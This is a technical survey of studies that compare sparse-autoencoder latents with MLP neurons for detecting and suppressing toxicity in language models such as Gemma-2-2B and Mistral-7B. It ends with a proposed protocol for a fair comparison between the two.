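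Suau and colleagues measured AURA's effect by generating 25 continuations of each prompt and counting the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. In Mistral-7B, AURA lowered this share from 38.0% to 17.3% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 6.24 to 6.96. In GPT2-XL, the share fell less, from 38.2% to 28.9%. Setting a carefully chosen number of top units to zero worked better than AURA in Mistral-7B, lowering the share to 10.3% with a perplexity of 6.78.

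Perplexity on Wikipedia seems to understate the damage to fluency. In a human evaluation across all seven models, annotators found AURA's continuation less toxic than the original in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%. But they found it less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, they found it less coherent in 50% and more coherent in 7%.

The choice of labels also limited what AURA could suppress. Suau and colleagues instructed a version of Falcon-7B to write like "a combative, unethical, and foolish person". Its toxicity score was 0.767, and AURA lowered it only to 0.697. They suggest that the Jigsaw sentences they used to rank the units may not capture what it means to be unethical or foolish.

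### Latents chosen from offensive words

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for toxic latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They used public SAEs on the residual stream at two layers of each model, with about 25,000 latents for GPT-2 and 16,000 or 65,000 for Gemma. They gave each model a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and took the ten latents that were active on the most tokens. They read automatic descriptions of these and discarded the irrelevant latents. A second method started with the five strongest latents but worked less well. Each method left three to eight latents per layer.

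This is a small number, but the procedure could not have found more than ten. It could also easily miss latents for polite hostility, since the sequence consisted of offensive terms. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of toxicity is narrow and their selection method may overlook latents for unclear or context-dependent toxicity.

Setting the chosen latents to zero reduced toxicity moderately. Detoxify scores on the same 1,199 prompts fell by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. DPO reduced toxicity more in both models.

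Steering with a single latent had a much larger effect. Goyal and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one latent's direction at every token, tried each chosen latent, and reported the one that reduced toxicity most. In GPT-2, a latent at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at the highest strengths. But nearly all of the text was already incoherent at much lower strengths, and incoherent text can easily score as non-toxic.

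The result for Gemma is more impressive. At the highest strength, one latent lowered toxicity to 0.11, a lower level than DPO or the four other methods tested achieved. A language model rated 250 samples about as fluent as the unedited model's text, and accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. One direction was therefore enough for a large and fairly selective change. Reporting only the best latent favours the method slightly, but there were at most eight to choose from.

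Steering only when a toxic latent was active also helped. In GPT-2, this preserved much more fluency than constant steering but reduced toxicity less. In Gemma, it worked nearly as well as constant steering. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma could still explain why racial slurs are harmful, though some of the offensive words in its answers were censored or altered. We would expect this if the latents mainly represent offensive words.

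With constant steering, toxicity was on average 0.062 higher with the best latent from the 65,000-latent SAE than with the best from the 16,000-latent SAE. The gap shrank to 0.01 when Goyal and colleagues combined the directions of all the toxic latents they had chosen in the wider SAE. They attribute the gap to feature splitting. In this case, the larger dictionary represented toxicity less compactly, because it needed several latents to do roughly what one did in the smaller SAE.

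### How SAE settings change the count

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) aimed to find as many distinct safety-related latents as possible, so that each could represent a narrow topic. They identified 1,758 across five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These latents cover pornography, politics, violence and terror, so they overlap with toxicity but don't cover everything a toxicity label does.

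To find candidates, Weng and colleagues wrote pairs of queries that differed only in whether they contained a given concept. They kept latents that were active on enough of the queries with the concept and on few of those without it, then had a language model describe each one. (They often call latents "neurons", but these are units of the SAE.)

They repeated the procedure at layer 17 with SAEs that each had 20,480 latents but differed in how many could be active at once. All but one of these SAEs reconstructed the MLP output.

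| Vector reconstructed | Latents active at once | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 1,160 |
| MLP output | 500 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 505 |

The model and the concepts are the same in every row, but the count ranges from 0 to 1,160, so the number of latents for a topic depends partly on the SAE. As with feature splitting, a higher count can give a more detailed description, but a detector then has to include more latents.

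Even a narrow topic can be hard to cover completely with a few latents. Weng and colleagues asked the model about 20 pornographic websites and tracked three latents related to adult content. One seemed to respond to a site's content and the other two to the form of its address. All three barely activated on OnlyFans, although the model confidently described it as an adult site. The model must have used other information, which an engineer monitoring only these latents would miss.

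### Comparing the counts

The table lists the main results, with arrows showing toxicity before and after the change. Lee and colleagues used Perspective scores, Yang and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues both used Detoxify scores, and Suau and colleagues used the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

| Study and model | Unit type | How they chose the units | Number | Outcome |
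|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 Medium | MLP neuron's column | Similarity to toxicity probe | 1 | Subtracting it: 0.453 → 0.305 |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 Medium after DPO | MLP neurons | Similarity to toxicity probe | 7 | Strengthening them: 0.208 → 0.458 |
| Yang and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | MLP neurons | Similarity to toxicity probe | 256 | Activations from after DPO: 0.488 → 0.482 |
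| Yang and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | MLP neurons | Toxic contribution fell during DPO | 123,898 | Activations from after DPO: 0.488 → 0.260 |
| Suau and colleagues, Mistral-7B | MLP units and MLP-output coordinates | AUROC on labelled sentences | All above 0.5 | Dampening them: 0.380 → 0.173 |
| Goyal and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Residual-stream latents | Offensive terms, then descriptions | 3–8 per layer | Zeroing them: down by 0.05–0.08 |
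| Goyal and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Residual-stream latent | Largest drop in toxicity | 1 | Subtracting its direction: down to 0.11 |
| Weng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MLP-output latents, layer 17 | Paired queries, then descriptions | 0–1,160 | Count only |

We can't conclude from these counts that toxicity takes fewer latents than neurons, because none of them is the smallest number of units that would detect or remove toxicity. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues chose how many neurons to take from the top of a ranking, while Goyal and colleagues started with no more than ten latents.

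The closest comparison is between the two studies of Gemma-2-2B, which used the same prompts and classifier. Zeroing three to eight latents lowered toxicity by 0.05 to 0.08, while changing 256 MLP neurons lowered it by only 0.006. The two studies made different changes, however, so we can't conclude from this gap that latents have a large advantage. Goyal and colleagues zeroed their latents, while Yang and colleagues moved their neurons to the averages they had after DPO, which may have been close to their original values. Zeroing the same 256 neurons could have had a much larger effect.

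The latents and neurons also come from different parts of the model. A residual-stream latent at layer 10 or 20 can combine the outputs of attention heads and thousands of MLP neurons in earlier layers. Zeroing it removes part of that combined output, whereas changing one neuron affects only what that neuron adds. We might therefore expect to need fewer residual-stream latents than MLP neurons, even if an SAE trained on MLP neuron activations had no advantage over the neurons.

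## What makes a comparison with neurons fair

A comparison could still mislead even if it used the same model, data and edits for neurons and latents, and used MLP neurons rather than coordinates. The best latent may have scored well by chance, or its score may depend little on what the SAE learned. Another training run might produce different latents, and the SAE may lose information that the neurons contain.

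### Choosing the best of many units

To see how much more a dictionary of 65,536 latents gains from lucky matches than the 768 residual-stream coordinates of GPT-2 small, suppose that every unit is useless, and that we score each one on 100 toxic and 100 non-toxic texts. A useless detector has an average AUROC of 0.5. With m toxic and n non-toxic texts, and no tied activations, the standard deviation of its AUROC is

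√[(m + n + 1) / 12mn] = √(201 / 120,000) ≈ 0.041

These scores roughly follow a bell curve. On average, the highest of 768 independent draws from a bell curve is about 3.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 65,536 is about 4.29 above it. The best AUROCs are therefore about:

- 0.5 + 3.16 × 0.041 ≈ 0.63 for 768 units
- 0.5 + 4.29 × 0.041 ≈ 0.68 for 65,536 units

(The bell curve slightly overstates the second figure.) The latents would look better, although no unit in either set can detect toxicity.

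To avoid rewarding lucky matches, researchers can choose the unit on one set of texts and score it on another. A unit that matched the concept only by chance has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on new texts, however many units it was chosen from. This works only if researchers also choose the layer, the SAE and k without looking at the test texts. Using more labeled texts also helps. With 2,000 texts of each kind, the best of 65,536 useless units would reach an AUROC of only about 0.54.

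Some scores are too high to be explained by luck, even without held-out data. On the sentences that Suau and colleagues used to rank units for toxicity, the best of a million useless units would score about 0.57 by chance, while their best units scored 0.85 to 0.90.

When labels are scarce, held-out scores can be slightly unfair to large dictionaries. Suppose each set of units also contains one useful unit with a true AUROC of 0.65. On 100 texts of each kind, it would outscore all the useless coordinates about 70% of the time, but all the useless latents only about a quarter of the time. When it doesn't, the researcher picks a useless unit, which scores about 0.5 on new texts. The dictionary would therefore do worse on average, even though it contains an equally good unit.

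Held-out data also can't remove every advantage of having more units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* warns that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, because some of tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. If the correlation holds across the model's activations, it will persist on new texts. Even a random direction usually correlates somewhat with toxicity, and the best of 65,536 random directions will correlate more strongly than the best of 768. To tell whether an SAE has learned anything useful, we need to compare it with a random dictionary of the same size.

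### Whether scores depend on what the SAE learned

In the same paper, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made such a comparison by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the latents' directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
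- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights keep their random starting values, and only the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the latents' directions can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting concepts with one latent, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on the RAVEL test of causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current evaluations aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

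These figures are for the best restricted version on each test, and no single version did well on every test. The table shows results averaged over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number per token.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
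| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

For detection, the Frozen Encoder is the most relevant baseline, because a probe reads only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes. The Frozen Decoder still has a trained encoder, so its score of 0.692 doesn't show that random latents are good detectors. The Frozen Encoder kept about 62% of the ordinary SAE's margin over chance with one latent, and 66% with five. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Training the encoder therefore helps, but a random encoder already achieves more than half of the ordinary SAE's margin over chance.

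The most striking editing result is that the Soft-Frozen Decoder matched the ordinary SAE. But its directions are less random than you might expect from the name. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value, the minimum allowed, can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that value, including one for a concept. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent can learn a lot within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a minimum of 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity from 0.6 to 0.31. The editing score still fell only to 0.681.

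Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted versions 30 times across two models. The ordinary SAEs were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, at probing with one latent in 21, and at editing in 20. In the second Gemma layer they tested, even the ordinary SAEs scored only about 0.51 on editing, roughly what an edit that changes nothing would score, so the editing test there could hardly distinguish good latents from bad ones.

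These baselines would be useful in a comparison with neurons. If a single latent detects toxicity better than a single neuron, but a Frozen Encoder latent does too, the advantage probably comes from having more directions to choose from.

### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each vector had 100 coordinates and combined an average of 20 of 3,200 features with random directions. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so in principle it could have one latent for each feature.

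When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. These results support Gao and colleagues' warning about relying on reconstruction scores. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models, because restricted TopK SAEs also came close to ordinary ones on Gemma-2-2B.

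A defender of SAEs could reply that the artificial data are unusually crowded. Suppose that every feature has strength 1 and each latent measures exactly the right direction. When 20 features are present in 100 dimensions, a latent for an absent feature picks up interference with a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45. About 40 absent features would then give a reading above 1, twice the number of features actually present. In Gemma, with 160 of 73,728 features present in 2,304 dimensions, only about five absent features would give a reading above 1. This calculation assumes that features point in random directions, which may not be true of real ones, but it suggests that real features could be easier to recover than those in the artificial test.

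### Random language models

Another check is to leave the language model untrained instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They gave 100 latents from each SAE an automated interpretability score, based on whether a language model could use a latent's description to recognise the tokens that activated it.

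In many settings, especially in larger models, latents from trained and random models had similar scores. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the model's input no longer showed whether two tokens were the same word.

Any given word is absent from most passages, so text is already sparse, and this is why random models can have interpretable latents. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are active. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has different directions but the same few active entries. An SAE can therefore find a latent for a particular word in a model that has learned nothing. If that word is a swear word, the latent might score well in a toxicity test.

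Heap and colleagues did find that training a model changed what SAEs learned from it. Latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas those in random models mostly responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which training made a clear difference. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer models, and another study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

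Random models are an equally useful baseline for neurons, as Ye and colleagues' probing tests showed.

### Whether another SAE would have the same latents

A model's MLP neurons are fixed once it has been trained, but its SAE latents depend on which SAE someone trains. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the latents depend on the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, using the encoder weights and the decoder weights separately. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

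Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3.1 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training increased the fraction shared.

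Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. A concept could therefore take one latent in one SAE and several in another, so an estimate of k from a single SAE is unreliable.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that previous work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents were shared. That work used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found were more stable than TopK SAEs.

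In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

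The unstable latents also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents activate less often. Removing the stable latents still did more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones. These results are only partly reassuring for toxicity, because a latent for a rare slur might be unstable.

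Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in different SAEs, but together they covered similar regions of activation space. Suppose a concept varies along two dimensions. One SAE might have a latent pointing exactly along the direction we want to detect, while another might have two latents, each at 45 degrees to it. A probe using one latent would do better on the first SAE, but a probe using two could do equally well on both. We should therefore expect seeds to matter most when k is very small, which is the range that claims about compactness usually focus on.

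### Whether latents are the smallest parts

The latents also change with the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on GPT-2 small. They compared the SAEs by "stitching", which means adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checking whether the reconstruction improves.

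Some latents from the larger SAE improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added to it, which means the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others made reconstruction worse because they repeated what the smaller SAE already represented, so they had to replace similar latents rather than be added alongside them. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest.

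Some latents in the larger SAEs seemed to combine concepts, because each resembled several latents in a smaller one. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of on the model's activations. It rebuilt each direction from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, combined entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with "E".

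Combining concepts in a single latent can lower L0 while raising k. Leask and colleagues give the example of circles, squares and triangles that can be red, green or blue. A small SAE could use three latents for the colours and three for the shapes, with two active at a time. A larger SAE could use nine latents, one for each combination, with one active at a time. Detecting "blue" would take one latent in the small SAE but three in the larger one.

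The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the latents' directions, so the larger SAE's latents may also contain information of their own. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A fair comparison can do the same, as long as the choice doesn't use the test data.

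### Whether the SAE suits the concept

The design of an SAE also affects which concepts its latents can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every design rests on an assumption about how the model arranges concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU latents work best when a flat boundary separates a concept from the others. TopK latents can separate concepts that lie at different angles, but TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which implicitly assumes all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

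They tested the first assumption on clusters of points in a plane, each cluster representing a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but their F1 never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate.

A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when it had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted better by using more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

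Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which activates latents according to how close the input is to a set of learned points. Its best latents had an F1 of 1 for both kinds of cluster in the plane, and it also did best on data from an image model. But all these tests used concepts that never occur together, whereas toxicity often occurs alongside other concepts, such as politics. It would still be risky to conclude from one SAE design that latents in general are bad at detecting toxicity.

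### Information the SAE leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction error can contain information about the concept being tested. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, this error changes with dictionary size. Replacing one layer's activations with zeros or their averages increases the model's loss, and "loss recovered" is the share of that increase avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead.

| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error | Loss recovered, zeros | Loss recovered, averages |
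|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but its error is still 42% as large. The final doubling in dictionary size reduced the error by only 6%.

The error can also concentrate on particular concepts. The SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 did not. The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 on inputs that did not activate this latent and 3.29 on inputs that did. The larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

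Variance explained is a poor measure of whether an SAE has lost a particular concept. Suppose activations have 2,304 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 within toxic texts and within non-toxic texts. If the two groups are equally common and their averages differ by 4 along one direction, that direction gives an AUROC of over 0.99. But the difference between the groups accounts for only about 0.2% of the total variance, so an SAE could in principle explain 99% of the variance and still lose that difference.

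The information an SAE loses doesn't make a detection test unfair to neurons or latents. A probe reading k latents can't use that information, which lowers its score, but the lower score reflects a real disadvantage of using latents. To measure this disadvantage, researchers can train one dense probe on the original activations, one on the SAE's reconstruction and one on the reconstruction error. If the probe on the error detects toxicity well, the SAE has left out useful information, and a better SAE might need fewer latents.

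Interventions need more care. If researchers replace the activations with an edited reconstruction, some of the effect may come from reconstruction error rather than the edit. The alternative is to add only the change caused by the edit to the original vector:

x′ = x + Σ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)Dᵢ

Here zᵢ′ is the new value of latent i. This avoids the extra damage, but any information about toxicity in the error stays in place, so the edit may seem less effective than it would with a better SAE. Reporting both results, along with the effect of an unedited reconstruction, would show how much the error matters.

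### A protocol for toxicity

No published experiment on toxicity deals with all of these problems. One that did could use a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, since researchers have already studied toxicity in that model, and follow these steps:

1. Record the layer's 9,216 MLP neurons and 2,304 MLP-output coordinates on every text. Count the positive and negative activations of each as separate units.
2. Train SAEs on the MLP neurons' activations, so that the latents can't draw on information the neurons lack. Use at least two designs and two dictionary sizes, such as 9,216 and 65,536, with five seeds for each. The smaller size tests whether latents still have an advantage when there are no more of them than neurons.
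3. Train Frozen Encoder and Frozen Decoder SAEs of the same sizes. Also run the main detection test on a copy of Gemma with random weights.
4. Collect texts that people have labelled as toxic or non-toxic, with profanity in half of each group. A unit that responds only to profanity will then have an AUROC of 0.5.
5. Divide the texts into three sets. Use the first to choose units and train probes, the second to choose the SAE design and settings, and the third only for the final scores.
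6. Choose k units of each kind by the same rule, for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. Fit a logistic regression to each selection and plot its test AUROC against k.
7. Learn one supervised direction from the training texts, using all the neurons, to show how well a single direction can do when labels are available.

With 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic test texts, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.007, so the test could detect a difference of about 0.02 between neurons and latents, though the variation between seeds may be larger.

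A second plot should show AUROC against description length, counting the bits needed to identify the units and specify the probe's weights. At 8 bits per weight, a probe on four latents out of 65,536 takes about 91 bits, and a probe on five units out of 9,216 takes about 99. Someone without the SAE would also need each latent's direction, which takes about 74,000 bits. The supervised direction takes about as many bits, so the plot should show the latents' description length both with and without their directions.

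The intervention test should use the same units. While the model continues a set of prompts, researchers would move the k chosen units towards their average values on non-toxic texts. People and a classifier would then rate the continuations for toxicity. Researchers should scale each edit to raise perplexity by the same amount, so that no method scores well by producing incoherent text. The edited model should also still be able to explain why a slur is harmful. For comparison, researchers should edit k randomly chosen units, and the equivalent latents from the Frozen Decoder SAE.

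The detection and intervention tests could favour different units. Four latents might detect toxicity as well as twenty neurons, while changing those latents might reduce toxicity no more than changing four neurons. Latents would then be better for monitoring but no better for editing. The results could also differ between texts with and without profanity, so the researchers should report them separately.
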